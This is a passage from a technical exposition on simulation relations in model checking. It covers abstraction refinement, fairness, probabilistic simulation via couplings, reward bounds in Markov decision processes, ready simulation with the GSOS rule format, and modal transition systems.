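The first half of the theorem is the basis of a common verification technique. The number of states in a system tends to grow exponentially with the number of its parallel components. Grumberg and Long note that symbolic methods, which represent sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, can sometimes handle 10¹⁰⁰ states or more. But many realistic systems are still too large for these methods.

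Existential abstraction, the construction T_f described earlier, replaces the system with a coarser one. Since T_f simulates the original, any ACTL* formula that holds in T_f also holds in the original, provided that neither has dead ends. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long show how to build an abstract model of a program without examining the full model, and apply their method to examples including a pipelined arithmetic circuit.

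A formula that fails in the abstract model may still hold in the detailed one. In *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, Ranzato and Tapparo distinguish ordinary preservation, in which a formula that holds in the abstract model also holds in the detailed one, from strong preservation, in which it holds in both or in neither. Only strong preservation allows us to conclude that a formula fails in the detailed model because it fails in the abstract one.

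Suppose the earlier program with counters x and y starts with x = 2 and y = 0, and we want to check that it never returns 000, the result for an odd y. Its abstraction records only whether x is zero and whether y is even, so it can leave the loop after one round and violate the property. The real program can't do this because x is still 1 after one round, so the abstraction's run is a spurious counterexample.

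Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method developed by Edmund Clarke and colleagues, uses such failures to improve the abstraction:

1. Build a coarse model and check the property. If it holds, it also holds in the original system.
2. If it fails, take the counterexample and try to replay it in the original system. If this succeeds, the original system violates the property.
3. If the replay gets stuck, find the coarse state where this happens. It contains detailed states that the replay can reach and others that have the next step, but none that do both. Split it so that the two groups are separate, and return to step 1.

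In the example, the replay gets stuck after the first subtraction because the coarse model allows x to become zero, but the real value is 1. A useful split records whether a positive x is even or odd. Subtracting one from a positive even x always gives a positive odd number, so the program cannot leave the loop after one round. In the refined model, x and y are either both even or both odd at the start of every round. When x reaches zero, y must therefore be even, so the model never returns 000. This proves the property whenever x and y both start even.

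The method adds detail to the model by splitting states, to remove runs that the original system lacks. An abstraction can instead leave out real runs. Such an abstraction refines the original, so a goal that is reachable in the abstraction is also reachable in the original, but safety in the abstraction does not prove safety in the original. Partial models with may and must steps combine both kinds of approximation in one structure, so checking a property can give a third answer, "unknown".

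### Checking one component at a time

Checking a system's components separately also avoids building the full system. In the synchronous composition M ‖ N that Grumberg and Long use, every step is a joint step of M and N, and the two components must agree on any labels they share. M alone simulates M ‖ N. The state m matches each state (m, n), and the simulation compares only the labels that M uses.

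An ACTL* property of M therefore holds in every system of this kind that contains M. An ECTL* property of M may fail, because N can block a run that the property depends on. If N blocks all runs, the composite has a dead end and, under the convention that paths are infinite, satisfies AF goal vacuously, as described above.

Often a component behaves correctly only if its surroundings do. Suppose that M refines an assumption H, that H ‖ N refines a second assumption K, and that M ‖ K satisfies an ACTL* formula φ. Then M ‖ N also satisfies φ, even if neither M nor N does so alone. The proof is a chain of simulations:

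> M ‖ N ⊑ M ‖ M ‖ N ⊑ M ‖ H ‖ N ⊑ M ‖ K

The first relation holds because two copies of M can always move together. The other two hold because replacing a component with one that simulates it can only add behaviour. Since φ holds for the rightmost model, it also holds for the leftmost model.

For ACTL, the assumptions can also be formulas. Grumberg and Long build a tableau for each ACTL formula, a structure that simulates exactly the systems that satisfy the formula. Checking whether a system satisfies the formula is therefore equivalent to checking whether it refines the tableau. Grumberg and Long implemented the method and used it to verify a simple CPU controller.

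### Fairness

The refined abstraction of the counter program still cannot show that the program eventually returns, because in it x can alternate between "positive and even" and "positive and odd" forever. If x can start at any natural number, no finite abstraction of this kind removes the problem. When x starts large enough, the program stays in the loop for more steps than there are coarse states, so it must visit some coarse state twice, and the abstraction can repeat that cycle forever.

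A fairness constraint excludes such runs by assumption. Grumberg and Long write it as a list of pairs (B, C) of sets of states. For each pair, a fair run that visits B infinitely often must also visit C infinitely often. The quantifiers A and E then range only over fair runs. Concurrent programs often need fairness assumptions too. *An introduction to model checking* (2008) switches on weak fairness in the model checker SPIN to show that a lift eventually serves every request, since otherwise a process could remain inactive forever.

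Plain simulation compares only steps and labels, so it can match a fair run with an unfair one. Suppose we add the constraint ({s₁}, {g}) to the system S. The run that loops at s₁ forever is now unfair, so AF goal becomes true. Let S° be the same system without the constraint. The looping run counts in S°, so AF goal is false there. But S° and S have the same steps and labels, so S° ⊑ S, and plain simulation does not preserve AF goal from S to S°.

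Grumberg and Long restore the theorem by changing the condition on related pairs. If (s, t) is in the relation, then for every fair path from s there must be a fair path from t such that the states at each position are also related. The induction then works as before, with "path" replaced by "fair path". Looking one step ahead is no longer enough to verify a pair, because the condition concerns entire infinite paths, and the matching path from t may depend on the whole path from s.

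Henzinger and colleagues use the same game to define fair simulation. In their definition, t fairly simulates s if Bob has a strategy that produces a fair run of t whenever Alice produces a fair run of s. Bob must still match each step as Alice makes it, without knowing how her run will continue. If her run is unfair, his need not be fair either.

This restores several properties of plain simulation. An algorithm can check fair simulation between finite systems in polynomial time, under both weak and strong fairness. If t fairly simulates s, every fair trace of s is also a fair trace of t. In logical terms, t fairly simulates s exactly when s satisfies every formula that t satisfies in a universal fragment of the μ-calculus interpreted over fair runs. The μ-calculus is a logic that defines temporal properties by recursion. Fair simulation also preserves ACTL* formulas over fair runs from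 t to s, because Bob's strategy supplies the matching fair path that the induction needs.

In the trap example, fairness makes one of the two simulations fail. If S has the constraint ({s₁}, {g}) and T has the corresponding constraint ({t₁}, {g′}), then T fairly simulates S, since it can copy every move, but S does not fairly simulate T. Alice moves to d and loops there, which is fair because her run never visits t₁. Bob must stay on unlabelled states, so he loops at s₁ forever and his run is unfair. The ACTL* formula AF goal now separates the systems, since it is true in S and false in T.

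The separation depends on the assumption that S eventually leaves s₁, but its steps do not guarantee this. If the real system can stay at s₁ forever, the proof of AF goal does not apply to it. A constraint can also be too strong for any run to satisfy, such as ({s₀, s₁, g}, ∅), which requires infinitely many visits to an empty set. Under Grumberg and Long's definition, a state without fair paths satisfies every formula that begins with A and refines any state with the same label, just as a dead end does when only infinite paths count.

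## Deterministic and probabilistic models, where the asymmetry can vanish

The jamming door and the trap both depend on nondeterminism. In a deterministic system, where each state has at most one step per action, two states that simulate each other are bisimilar.

In a deterministic model, mutual similarity is a bisimulation. Suppose s ⊑ t and t ⊑ s, and let s –a→ s′. Since t simulates s, it has an a-step to some t′ with s′ ⊑ t′. Since s simulates t, it must match that step, and its only a-step leads to s′, so t′ ⊑ s′. Hence s′ and t′ also simulate each other. The same argument applies to the steps of t.

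Even for deterministic processes, simulation in one direction is weaker than bisimilarity. For example, a.(b + c) simulates a.b, but a.b does not simulate a.(b + c) because it cannot do c after a. If every action is also available in every state, s ⊑ t alone implies s ~ t. Each state then has exactly one a-step for every action a, so a simulation that relates two states also relates their a-successors. Its converse is therefore also a simulation, which makes it a bisimulation.

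Probabilistic models follow the same pattern, although a single action can lead to many states.

### Matching one distribution with another

A labelled Markov chain has at most one distribution over next states for each state s and action a. We write P(s, a, X) for the probability that action a leads from s into the set of states X. The probabilities may sum to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the action leads nowhere, for example because a program runs forever.

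To match a step of s with a step of t, one has to match two distributions, μ and ν. A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution ω on pairs of states with μ and ν as its marginals:

> Σᵥ ω(u, v) = μ(u) for every u, and Σᵤ ω(u, v) = ν(v) for every v.

A coupling divides the probability of each state u into portions and assigns each portion to a state v. A relation R is a probabilistic simulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R and every step s –a→ μ, there is a step t –a→ ν and a coupling of μ and ν that gives positive probability only to pairs in R. If states have labels, related states must have the same label.

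Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues (2008), in *Flow Faster*, use this definition under the older name "weight function". When a distribution's probabilities sum to less than one, they assign the missing probability to a dummy state ⊥. Every state simulates ⊥, but ⊥ simulates only itself.

Let D be a door that, when pushed, opens with probability 0.9 and jams with probability 0.1, and let P be the reliable door from before. P simulates D through the coupling that assigns probability 0.9 to the pair (b, b) and 0.1 to the pair (0, b). D does not simulate P, because a push on P leads to b with probability 1, only b can simulate b, and D reaches b with probability 0.9. With the nondeterministic door Q, Bob could choose the step on which the door opens and ignore the other, but a coupling must use all of D's distribution, including the jam.

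Baier's *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Testing Probabilistic Bisimulation and Simulation* showed that finding a coupling is a network flow problem. Pipes of capacity μ(u) run from a source to each state u on the left, pipes of capacity ν(v) run from each state v on the right to a sink, and a pipe of unlimited capacity runs from u to v whenever (u, v) is in R. A suitable coupling exists exactly when the network can carry a total flow of 1. This test replaces the search for a matching step in the deletion procedure described earlier, which still finds the largest simulation in polynomial time. For Markov chains, Zhang and colleagues reduced the time from order n⁷/log n to order m²n by reusing each flow in the next round.

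The flow formulation also gives a test that does not use couplings. Let R(X) be the set of states related to some member of X. A suitable coupling exists exactly when P(s, a, X) ≤ P(t, a, R(X)) for every set X, because a set that violates this inequality is a bottleneck in the network. Several authors define simulation by this inequality.

### Why mutual simulation becomes bisimulation

A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation whose related states reach each equivalence class with the same probability under every action. Two states of a labelled Markov chain are bisimilar exactly when they simulate each other. Crubillé and Dal Lago state this without proof in *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi* (2014) and note that it fails for nondeterministic systems. Dal Lago, Sangiorgi and Alberti had already proved the result in *On Coinductive Equivalences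 for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs* (2013).

Let E be a class of states that all simulate each other. Let X contain every state that simulates a member of E, and let Y be X without E. Both sets are upward closed, meaning that any state that simulates a member is also in the set. X is upward closed because simulation is transitive. For Y, suppose a state e in E simulated some y in Y. Since y simulates a member of E, it also simulates e, so y would belong to E, which contradicts the definition of Y.

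Simulation can only raise the probability of reaching an upward-closed set. If s and t simulate each other, they therefore reach X with the same probability, and likewise Y. Subtracting gives the result:

> P(s, a, E) = P(s, a, X) − P(s, a, Y) = P(t, a, X) − P(t, a, Y) = P(t, a, E).

The argument fails for nondeterministic systems at the subtraction step. For the doors P and Q, let E be the class of the jammed state 0, so that X contains every state and Y contains every state except 0. Both doors can reach X and Y, but only Q can reach E, so knowing whether a set is reachable does not determine whether its parts are.

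The result also follows from a theorem about logic in Desharnais's *Labelled Markov processes* (1999). Let the formula ⟨a⟩_q φ mean that action a leads to a state satisfying φ with probability greater than q, and consider the logic built from true, ∧ and these operators. If s ⊑ t, then t satisfies every formula that s satisfies, because the set of states satisfying a formula is upward closed. States that simulate each other therefore satisfy the same formulas. Desharnais proved that states satisfying the same formulas are bisimilar, even though the logic has no negation.

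The formula ⟨a⟩₀.₉₅⟨b⟩₀true separates P from D without negation, which was needed to separate P from the nondeterministic door Q. It holds when a push opens the door with probability above 0.95, so it is true of P and false of D.

Desharnais adds "or" to the logic to characterise simulation in one direction. Suppose one vending machine offers only tea half the time and only coffee the other half, while a second offers both drinks half the time and nothing the other half. The second machine satisfies every formula without "or" that the first satisfies, but it does not simulate the first, because the first supplies some drink with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5.

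A similar equality holds for weak simulation, which lets one model take extra steps that change nothing visible. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Hermanns and colleagues, 2003) shows that weak simulation in both directions coincides with weak bisimulation on Markov chains.

Simulation can still be less well behaved than bisimilarity. In the programming language that Crubillé and Dal Lago study, two programs are bisimilar exactly when they terminate with the same probability in every surrounding program. Simulation does not match the corresponding one-way comparison, in which the first program terminates with at most the same probability as the second in every surrounding program.

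### One direction is enough in an ordinary decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that chooses actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Consider an MDP that meets four conditions:

- Every action is available in every state.
- Each state and action have exactly one distribution over next states, with probabilities that sum to one.
- An action can match only an action with the same name.
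- Related states must have equal labels.

Under these conditions, the converse of every simulation is a simulation. Let R be a simulation containing (s, t), and let a be any action. Let μ be the only distribution that s has for a, and ν the only one that t has. Since R is a simulation, some coupling ω of μ and ν gives positive probability only to pairs in R. Its transpose, ω′(v, u) = ω(u, v), has marginals ν and μ and gives positive probability only to pairs in the converse of R, so it matches the a-step of t with the a-step of s. The labels of s and t also match, since equality is symmetric.

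The relation ⊑ is therefore symmetric as well as reflexive and transitive, which makes it an equivalence relation. Dal Lago and colleagues show that a symmetric simulation is a bisimulation, so in such a model s ⊑ t implies s ~ t. If an agent found that its new world model simulates its old one in this strict sense, it would have shown that the two are bisimilar.

States can be distinguished here only through their labels. If every state had the same label, any coupling would satisfy the simulation condition, so the relation containing all pairs of states would be a simulation and all states would be bisimilar.

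### The trap with probabilities

In the trap example, the systems S and T simulated each other because S could match T's move into the trap state d by looping at s₁ forever. Suppose instead that s₁ loops with probability 0.9 and moves to the goal g with probability 0.1, while d still loops with probability 1. Because d moves only to itself, the only coupling of these two distributions gives 0.9 to the pair (d, s₁) and 0.1 to the pair (d, g). The second pair is not allowed, since g has the label "goal" and d has no label, so s₁ does not simulate d.

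No other state of S simulates d either. The goal has the wrong label, and s₀ moves to s₁ with certainty, so s₀ could simulate d only if s₁ did. If T moves from t₀ to d with any positive probability, S does not simulate T. T does not simulate S either, because some of the probability of reaching s₁ would have to be matched with d, which does not simulate s₁. If the choice between t₁ and d is nondeterministic instead, t₀ has two distributions for the same step. T then simulates S by choosing t₁, but S does not simulate T.

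The argument works for any positive escape probability, even one in a billion. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, regard this sensitivity as a defect when the probabilities are estimates. They compare a state that loops forever with one that escapes with probability ε. They define the distance between two states as the probability that their runs ever show different labels, under the coupling that makes this least likely. The states are bisimilar and the distance is 0 when ε = 0, but the distance is 1 for every ε > 0 because the second state eventually escapes with probability 1.

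If ε were one in a million, an observer watching a thousand steps would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing an escape. Data that suggest ε = 0 are therefore weak grounds for merging the two states. Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter relation, robust bisimilarity, which requires a coupling under which the two runs reach the same state with probability 1. Small errors in the transition probabilities then produce only small distances. Two states that loop separately forever do not qualify, even if their labels agree.

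### What restores the direction

Relaxing the conditions on MDPs can make ⊑ directional again, but it does not always separate mutual simulation from bisimulation.

| Model | Does s ⊑ t imply s ~ t? | Does mutual simulation imply s ~ t? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP meeting all four conditions | yes | yes |
| Some actions missing in some states | no | yes |
| Probabilities may sum to less than one | no | yes |
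| Labels or rewards compared by order | no | yes |
| Several distributions for one action | no | no |

*Missing actions.* An action that is available only at t gives no coupling to transpose.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one state moves on with probability 1/8 and another with probability 7/8, and each otherwise stops. The second simulates the first because ⊥, which represents stopping, absorbs the difference. The first cannot simulate the second because its probability of moving on is too low. For the programs that Dal Lago and colleagues study, if program N simulates program M, then M is at most as likely to terminate as N. Replacing ⊥ with an ordinary state that has its own label removes the asymmetry, since only that state can then match a stop.

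Probabilistic automata, which Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch studied, allow a state to have several distributions for the same action. A simulating state must match each distribution of the state it simulates but may have more. Ordinary nondeterministic systems are the special case in which every distribution puts probability 1 on a single state, so the doors P and Q again simulate each other without being bisimilar.

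A common relaxation lets the simulating state mix its distributions at random. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which s₂ has the same two distributions as s₁ and a third that is an even mixture of them. s₂ simulates s₁ with or without mixing, but s₁ simulates s₂ only with mixing, which lets it match the third distribution by tossing a fair coin to choose between its own two. In an MDP with one distribution per action, there is nothing to mix, so the two versions of simulation are the same.

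Sets of distributions also arise when a model gives only a range for each probability. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, label the transitions of a specification with sets of allowed probabilities. In an interval MDP, a push might open one door with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If we treat these ranges as sets of available distributions, the doors simulate each other. Each can match any distribution of the other by opening with probability 0.9, since an open door simulates a jammed one. Planning in a robust MDP assumes the least favourable distribution, so there the doors differ, because the first is guaranteed to open with probability at least 0.7 and the second with probability at least 0.5.

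Simulation still transfers some probabilistic guarantees between such models. PCTL is a version of CTL that replaces "every run" and "some run" with bounds on probability. According to *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), simulation preserves the liveness formulas of PCTL and reflects its safety formulas. For example, if s ⊑ t and the probability of reaching a hazard from t is at most 0.01 however the nondeterminism is resolved, the same bound holds at s. Simulation is not necessary for this transfer, since it is stricter than the order given by safety formulas alone, as *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) points out.

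### Rewards compared by order

Suppose a finite MDP has at least one action in every state, and each action's transition probabilities sum to one. Action a earns a reward r(s, a) in state s, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total discounted reward from s. A relation R between states is an ordered simulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R and every action a available at s, a is also available at t, r(s, a) ≤ r(t, a), and some coupling of a's next-state distributions from s and t gives positive probability only to pairs in R.

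If R contains (s, t), then V*(s) ≤ V*(t). Value iteration, the standard method for computing V*, gives a short proof. It starts with V₀ = 0 for every state and repeats the update

> Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σᵤ P(s, a, u) Vₙ(u) ].

The inequality holds for V₀. Suppose it holds for Vₙ on all pairs in R, and let a be the best action in the update for s. Action a is available at t and earns at least as much there. With ω the coupling for a,

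> Σᵤ P(s, a, u) Vₙ(u) = Σᵤ,ᵥ ω(u, v) Vₙ(u) ≤ Σᵤ,ᵥ ω(u, v) Vₙ(v) = Σᵥ P(t, a, v) Vₙ(v).

The equalities use the marginals of ω, and the inequality uses the fact that ω gives positive probability only to pairs in R. So a is worth at least as much in the update for t as in the update for s, and taking the maximum over actions gives Vₙ₊₁(s) ≤ Vₙ₊₁(t). Since Vₙ converges to V*, the bound follows.

The assumption that every state has an action matters when rewards can be negative. A state without actions has value 0, and every state simulates it, including one whose only action loops forever with reward −1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the looping state has value −10, so the bound fails. If all rewards are at least zero, the bound holds even when some states have no actions or transition probabilities sum to less than 1.

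The bound applies to the value of the best action and does not identify that action. Suppose an agent can take the stairs or the lift, and each leads either to a goal state or to a stuck state. In both states the agent can only wait, which earns 1 per step at the goal and 0 when stuck. With γ = 0.9 the goal is worth 10, so an action that reaches it with probability p is worth 9p. States s and t represent the same position in two models.

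| Action | Chance of reaching the goal from s | Value at s | Chance of reaching the goal from t | Value at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Lift | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The goal simulates the stuck state under this definition, and t simulates s. For the lift, the coupling assigns probability 0.3 to the pair (goal, goal), 0.6 to (stuck, goal) and 0.1 to (stuck, stuck). A similar coupling works for the stairs. V*(s) = 4.5 is less than V*(t) = 8.1, as the bound requires, but the best action is the stairs at s and the lift at t.

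If t is accurate, an agent that plans with the lower model s takes the stairs and obtains 5.4, which is more than the 4.5 it expected but less than the 8.1 it would have obtained from the lift. If s is accurate, an agent that plans with t takes the lift and expects 8.1 but obtains 2.7, which is less than the 4.5 it would have obtained from the stairs.

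## Ready simulation and the actions a system refuses

In a deterministic system, s ⊑ t can fall short of bisimilarity only because t may offer actions that s refuses. Ready simulation forbids this. The ready set of a state s, written ready(s), contains the actions available in s. A ready simulation is a simulation in which every related pair (s, t) also satisfies

> ready(s) = ready(t).

State t ready-simulates s, written s ⊑ᵣ t, when some ready simulation contains (s, t). In any simulation, t can match each step of s, so t offers every action that s offers. A ready simulation also requires t to refuse every action that s refuses.

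Bisimulation is stricter because s must match every step of t, whereas ready simulation only requires s to have some step with the same action. In a deterministic system, s has at most one step for each action, so s ⊑ᵣ t implies s ~ t.

The new condition distinguishes the reliable door P = a.b from the door that may jam, Q = a.b + a. When Q jams, it reaches 0, whose ready set is empty. P's only a-step leads to b, whose ready set is {b}, so P cannot match Q's step and Q ⊑ᵣ P is false. The opposite direction, P ⊑ᵣ Q, holds. In general, a.s ⊑ᵣ a.s + a.t for any s and t, because the process on the right can also take the a-step to s and has the same ready set as a.s. A specification may therefore list outcomes of an action that the implementation never produces.

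### A logic of refusals

*Bisimulation Can’t Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003) describes the properties that ready simulation preserves using denial formulas. These extend the positive formulas of Hennessy–Milner logic with ¬a, which holds at a state that refuses a. In finitely branching systems, s ⊑ᵣ t exactly when every denial formula that holds at s also holds at t.

The proof for positive formulas needs one more case in each direction. If s ⊑ᵣ t and ¬a holds of s, then s refuses a, so t also refuses a. Conversely, if t satisfies every denial formula that s satisfies, then t satisfies ¬a for each action a that s refuses, so the two ready sets are equal.

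"Some push jams the door", the formula that separated the two doors, is the denial formula ⟨a⟩¬b. Its negation, "every push opens the door", is not a denial formula, but it carries over in the opposite direction, from t to s.

Ready sets can also serve as state labels. Every ready simulation is then a simulation between labelled structures, so the preservation theorem for ACTL* and ECTL* applies to formulas about which actions are available. If s ⊑ᵣ t and s has a run on which an action is blocked forever, then t also has a run on which that action is blocked forever. Plain simulation does not ensure this, since t might offer the action at every point.

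For properties that pass from t to s, the difference is as follows.

| Property of t | Does s inherit it if s ⊑ t? | Does s inherit it if s ⊑ᵣ t? |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable state offers action b | yes | yes |
| Every reachable state offers "stop" | no | yes |
| No run ends in a deadlock | no | yes |
| From every reachable state, the goal can still be reached | no | no |

The first row is a safety property, which plain simulation already preserves from t to s. The second and third rows need equal ready sets, which ensure that if s can reach a state that refuses "stop", or one that refuses everything, so can t. An unplugged vending machine, which refuses everything, therefore does not ready-refine a working one. Matched runs also stop together, so the preservation theorem no longer needs the assumption that every state has an outgoing step.

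The last row fails because a ready set contains only the actions possible in the next step. In the trap example, S and T simulate each other, although only T has a state d that cannot reach the goal. If all their steps have the same name, every state has the same ready set, and both simulations are ready simulations. Ready simulation would detect the trap if the final step into the goal had its own name, "leave", because s₁ offers "leave" and d does not. But if s₁ had to take an ordinary step to another state before it could leave, its ready set would again match d's.

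### Two links that ready-simulate each other

Even mutual ready simulation is weaker than bisimulation. Consider these two processes:

> X = a.(b.c + b.d)
>
> Y = X + a.b.c

X and Y can describe a communication link that handles one message. The link accepts the message (a), waits (b), and then either reports its loss (c) or delivers it (d). In X, the outcome is not decided until the wait. In Y, the link can also lose the message while accepting it, and then it can only report the loss after the wait. Bloom and colleagues give a repeating version of this link as a practical example of the difference.

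X ⊑ᵣ Y holds because Y has every step that X has and the same ready set. The relation containing (Y, X), (b.c, b.c + b.d) and every pair (s, s) shows that Y ⊑ᵣ X. When Y moves to b.c, X matches this by moving to b.c + b.d, and both states offer only b. When b.c then moves to c, b.c + b.d also moves to c, and from there the two processes are identical.

In the bisimulation game, Alice first moves from Y to b.c, and Bob has to answer with X's step to b.c + b.d. She then switches sides and moves from b.c + b.d to d. Bob can only move from b.c to c, so he cannot match the delivery that follows. The formula ⟨a⟩[b]⟨c⟩true is true of Y and false of X. It means that the link can accept a message in a way after which every wait leads to a state where it can report a loss.

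The simpler formula ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩⟨d⟩true also separates them. It has one negation, so 2-nested simulation detects the difference too. But the negation applies to two successive actions, and denial formulas can negate only a single action. The requirement that delivery stay possible after acceptance, [a]⟨b⟩⟨d⟩true, holds for X but not for Y, so mutual ready simulation does not preserve it.

### Which differences an observer can detect

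In work first published in 1988 and in a longer version in 1995, Bloom and colleagues asked whether bisimulation distinguishes processes that no experiment could tell apart. They were not trying to strengthen simulation. On this view, as with the observer for 2-nested simulation, two processes differ only if some surrounding program gives them different complete traces.

Whether bisimulation matches what an observer can see depends on which operators the surrounding program may use. It would match if the program could use an operator that takes two processes and emits a signal when they are not bisimilar. Bloom and colleagues reject this operator because it is defined using bisimulation, the notion it is supposed to justify. A similar operator could justify almost any distinction, even one between a and a + a. They also point out that nobody wants such an operator in a programming language.

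Bloom and colleagues consider all operators definable by rules in a format they call GSOS. Each rule lets a compound process take a step if certain parts can currently take certain actions and certain parts cannot take others. The format covers the standard operators of process languages and also allows copying a running process. They prove that two processes have the same complete traces in every GSOS program exactly when they ready-simulate each other. X and Y ready-simulate each other, so no GSOS program can tell them apart.

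To show that an observer can detect everything that ready simulation distinguishes, they turn each denial formula into a test:

- For ⟨a⟩φ, the test takes an a-step, records a success and then tests φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it copies the process and tests one formula on each copy.
- For ¬a, it attempts a and records a failure if the attempt succeeds.

A process satisfies the formula exactly when some run of the test records all the required successes and no failures. The processes a.a + a.b and a.a + a.b + a.(a + b) are equivalent in CSP, Tony Hoare's process language, but only the second can reach a state that offers both a and b. An observer can tell the processes apart by copying that state and trying each action on a separate copy. Copying does not help with [b]⟨c⟩true, because each copy takes one b-step and the observer never learns whether the copies have covered every possible b-step.

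Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, arrived at the same relation independently and called it 2/3-bisimulation. Bloom and colleagues started from the logic. They credit the definition in terms of related pairs of states to Larsen and Skou and, independently, to van Glabbeek. Bloom and colleagues also report an algorithm that decides ready similarity in O(mn + n²) time for systems with n states and m steps.

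Their case against bisimulation depends on the rule format. Suppose a test could check whether a process has a b-step to a state that offers d, without taking either step. After acceptance, the test emits "ok" if the process has such a step and stops otherwise. The test always emits "ok" on X but can stop without emitting it on Y. GSOS excludes the rule this test needs because the rule has lookahead, meaning that one condition concerns a state reached in another condition. The observer for 2-nested simulation uses rules that may have lookahead but cannot have conditions about refusals. Groote and Vaandrager study this format in *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence*.

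Bloom and colleagues object that rules with lookahead can give a process infinitely many next steps or make it undecidable whether a step exists. Such rules can also be contradictory when combined with conditions about refusals. The "ok" test, which separates X from Y, has none of these faults, so the objection applies to the format as a whole and not to this test. The argument also concerns what an observer can detect from outside. Someone who has the model can still state a goal, such as keeping delivery possible, that depends on the difference between X and Y.

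### When a refusal triggers a step

A rule with a negative premise lets a compound process act because one of its parts cannot. Van Glabbeek uses an operator of this kind to model a receiver that drops messages it is not ready for. With "cancel" as the message, the operator, written en, has two rules:

> If x –a→ x′, then en(x) –a→ en(x′), for every action a.
>
> If x refuses cancel, then en(x) –cancel→ en(x).

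An order process that can either ship or accept a cancellation simulates one that can only ship, so ship ⊑ ship + cancel holds for plain simulation. But en(ship) drops a cancellation and can still ship afterwards, whereas en(ship + cancel) accepts the cancellation and then cannot ship. Only en(ship) has the trace "cancel, ship", so en(ship) ⊑ en(ship + cancel) is false.

This breaks the usual argument for replacing a component with its refinement. The process ship refines ship + cancel, and the system built from ship + cancel never ships an order after a cancellation. Replacing ship + cancel with ship violates that safety property, because the system behaves in a new way when the component cannot perform cancel. Ready simulation does not permit the replacement, since the two processes have different ready sets.

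If s ⊑ᵣ t, on the other hand, then en(s) ⊑ᵣ en(t). To prove this, we relate en(s) to en(t) for every such pair. If en(s) moves because s moves, t can match the step, and the resulting states are again related. If en(s) drops a cancellation because s refuses it, t refuses it too, so en(t) can also drop it. The ready sets of en(s) and en(t) are equal because both are the ready set shared by s and t with "cancel" added.

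Bloom and colleagues prove the same for every GSOS operator, including sequencing, which starts a second process once the first refuses every action. They show that any step of a program follows from a finite list of conditions, each requiring a component to take or refuse an action. If s meets these conditions and s ⊑ᵣ t, then t meets them too. Plain simulation transfers only the conditions that require taking an action, so it is safe in general only for rules without negative premises.

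### Components that call themselves

Programs often define a component by an equation that refers to the component itself. For example, Z = a.b.Z describes a reliable door that people use repeatedly. Replacing part of such a component also changes every later round, so checking one round might not seem enough.

Van Glabbeek's 2025 paper shows that one round is enough if the equation is guarded and the rules for the operators have no lookahead, though they may have negative premises. Guarded means roughly that the equation's first step does not depend on what Z can do. For example, Z = a.b.Z is guarded because a comes first, while Z = Z is unguarded and every process solves it. With negative premises, an unguarded equation can also have no solution. If α(x) can do a exactly when x cannot, a solution of Z = α(Z) could do a exactly when it could not.

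With lookahead, a guarded recursive equation need not have a unique solution. Suppose f(x) can do exactly what x can do once x has taken an a-step. Then f(a.Z) behaves like Z, so every process solves Z = f(a.Z), even though Z is guarded by the action a.

For a guarded equation Z = E(Z), van Glabbeek proves that if p ⊑ᵣ E(p) and E(q) ⊑ᵣ q, then p ⊑ᵣ q. The proof relies mainly on E(p) and E(q) having the same first steps, because guardedness makes those steps independent of what replaces Z. After such a step, the remaining expressions differ only in that one contains p where the other contains q. The two assumptions allow p to be replaced with E(p) and q with E(q), which makes the next step independent of p and q as well. The same result holds for plain simulation if no rule has a negative premise. It also covers systems of equations for components that call one another.

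Suppose next that a designer replaces the body F of an equation with E, where E(r) ⊑ᵣ F(r) for every process r. Let e solve Z = E(Z) and let f solve Z = F(Z). Then E(f) ⊑ᵣ F(f), and F(f) behaves like f, so if E is guarded, the theorem gives e ⊑ᵣ f. A similar argument works if only F is guarded. For the door, let E(Z) = a.b.Z and F(Z) = a.b.Z + a. Since a.b.r ⊑ᵣ a.b.r + a for every r, the door that works every time refines the door that may jam on any push. The designer compares the two bodies once and does not have to construct a relation between the doors' unlimited runs.

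Comparing traces does not always support this kind of reasoning. Suppose a process p chooses at the start to take any positive finite number of a-steps and then does b, while q has the same options but can also choose to repeat a forever. Both solve Z = a.b + a.Z if the two sides only need to have the same traces, even counting infinite ones, yet p always reaches b and q may not. Ready simulation rules out p as a solution because a.b + a.p can still choose any positive finite number of further a-steps after its first, whereas p has already fixed its number by then.

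These results assume that every step is visible. With internal steps, it is less clear when a process refuses an action, since it may offer the action after hidden computation or compute forever without offering it. Bloom and colleagues left that case open. Aceto, de Frutos Escrig and colleagues report in *Axiomatizing Weak Ready Simulation Semantics over BCCSP* that several authors have since proposed versions of ready simulation for internal steps. Van Glabbeek leaves for future work the extension of the recursion theorem to relations that ignore internal steps.

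## Modal transition systems and the refinement of partial models

Under ready simulation, an implementation must offer exactly the actions that its specification offers. Many specifications need more freedom because some behaviour is essential while the rest is optional or not yet known. To allow this, *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced what are now called modal transition systems, which distinguish required from permitted behaviour. *Modal Transition Systems* (Křetínský, 2014) reports that one early industrial use was an air-traffic system at Heathrow.

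A modal transition system has two kinds of step between its states. A may step, written s –a⇢ s′, is one that an implementation is allowed to have. A must step, written s –a→ s′, is one that every implementation needs. Every must step is also a may step, because a required step has to be allowed. An implementation can leave out the other may steps. In an ordinary transition system, every may step is also a must step, so no step is optional.

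### Modal refinement

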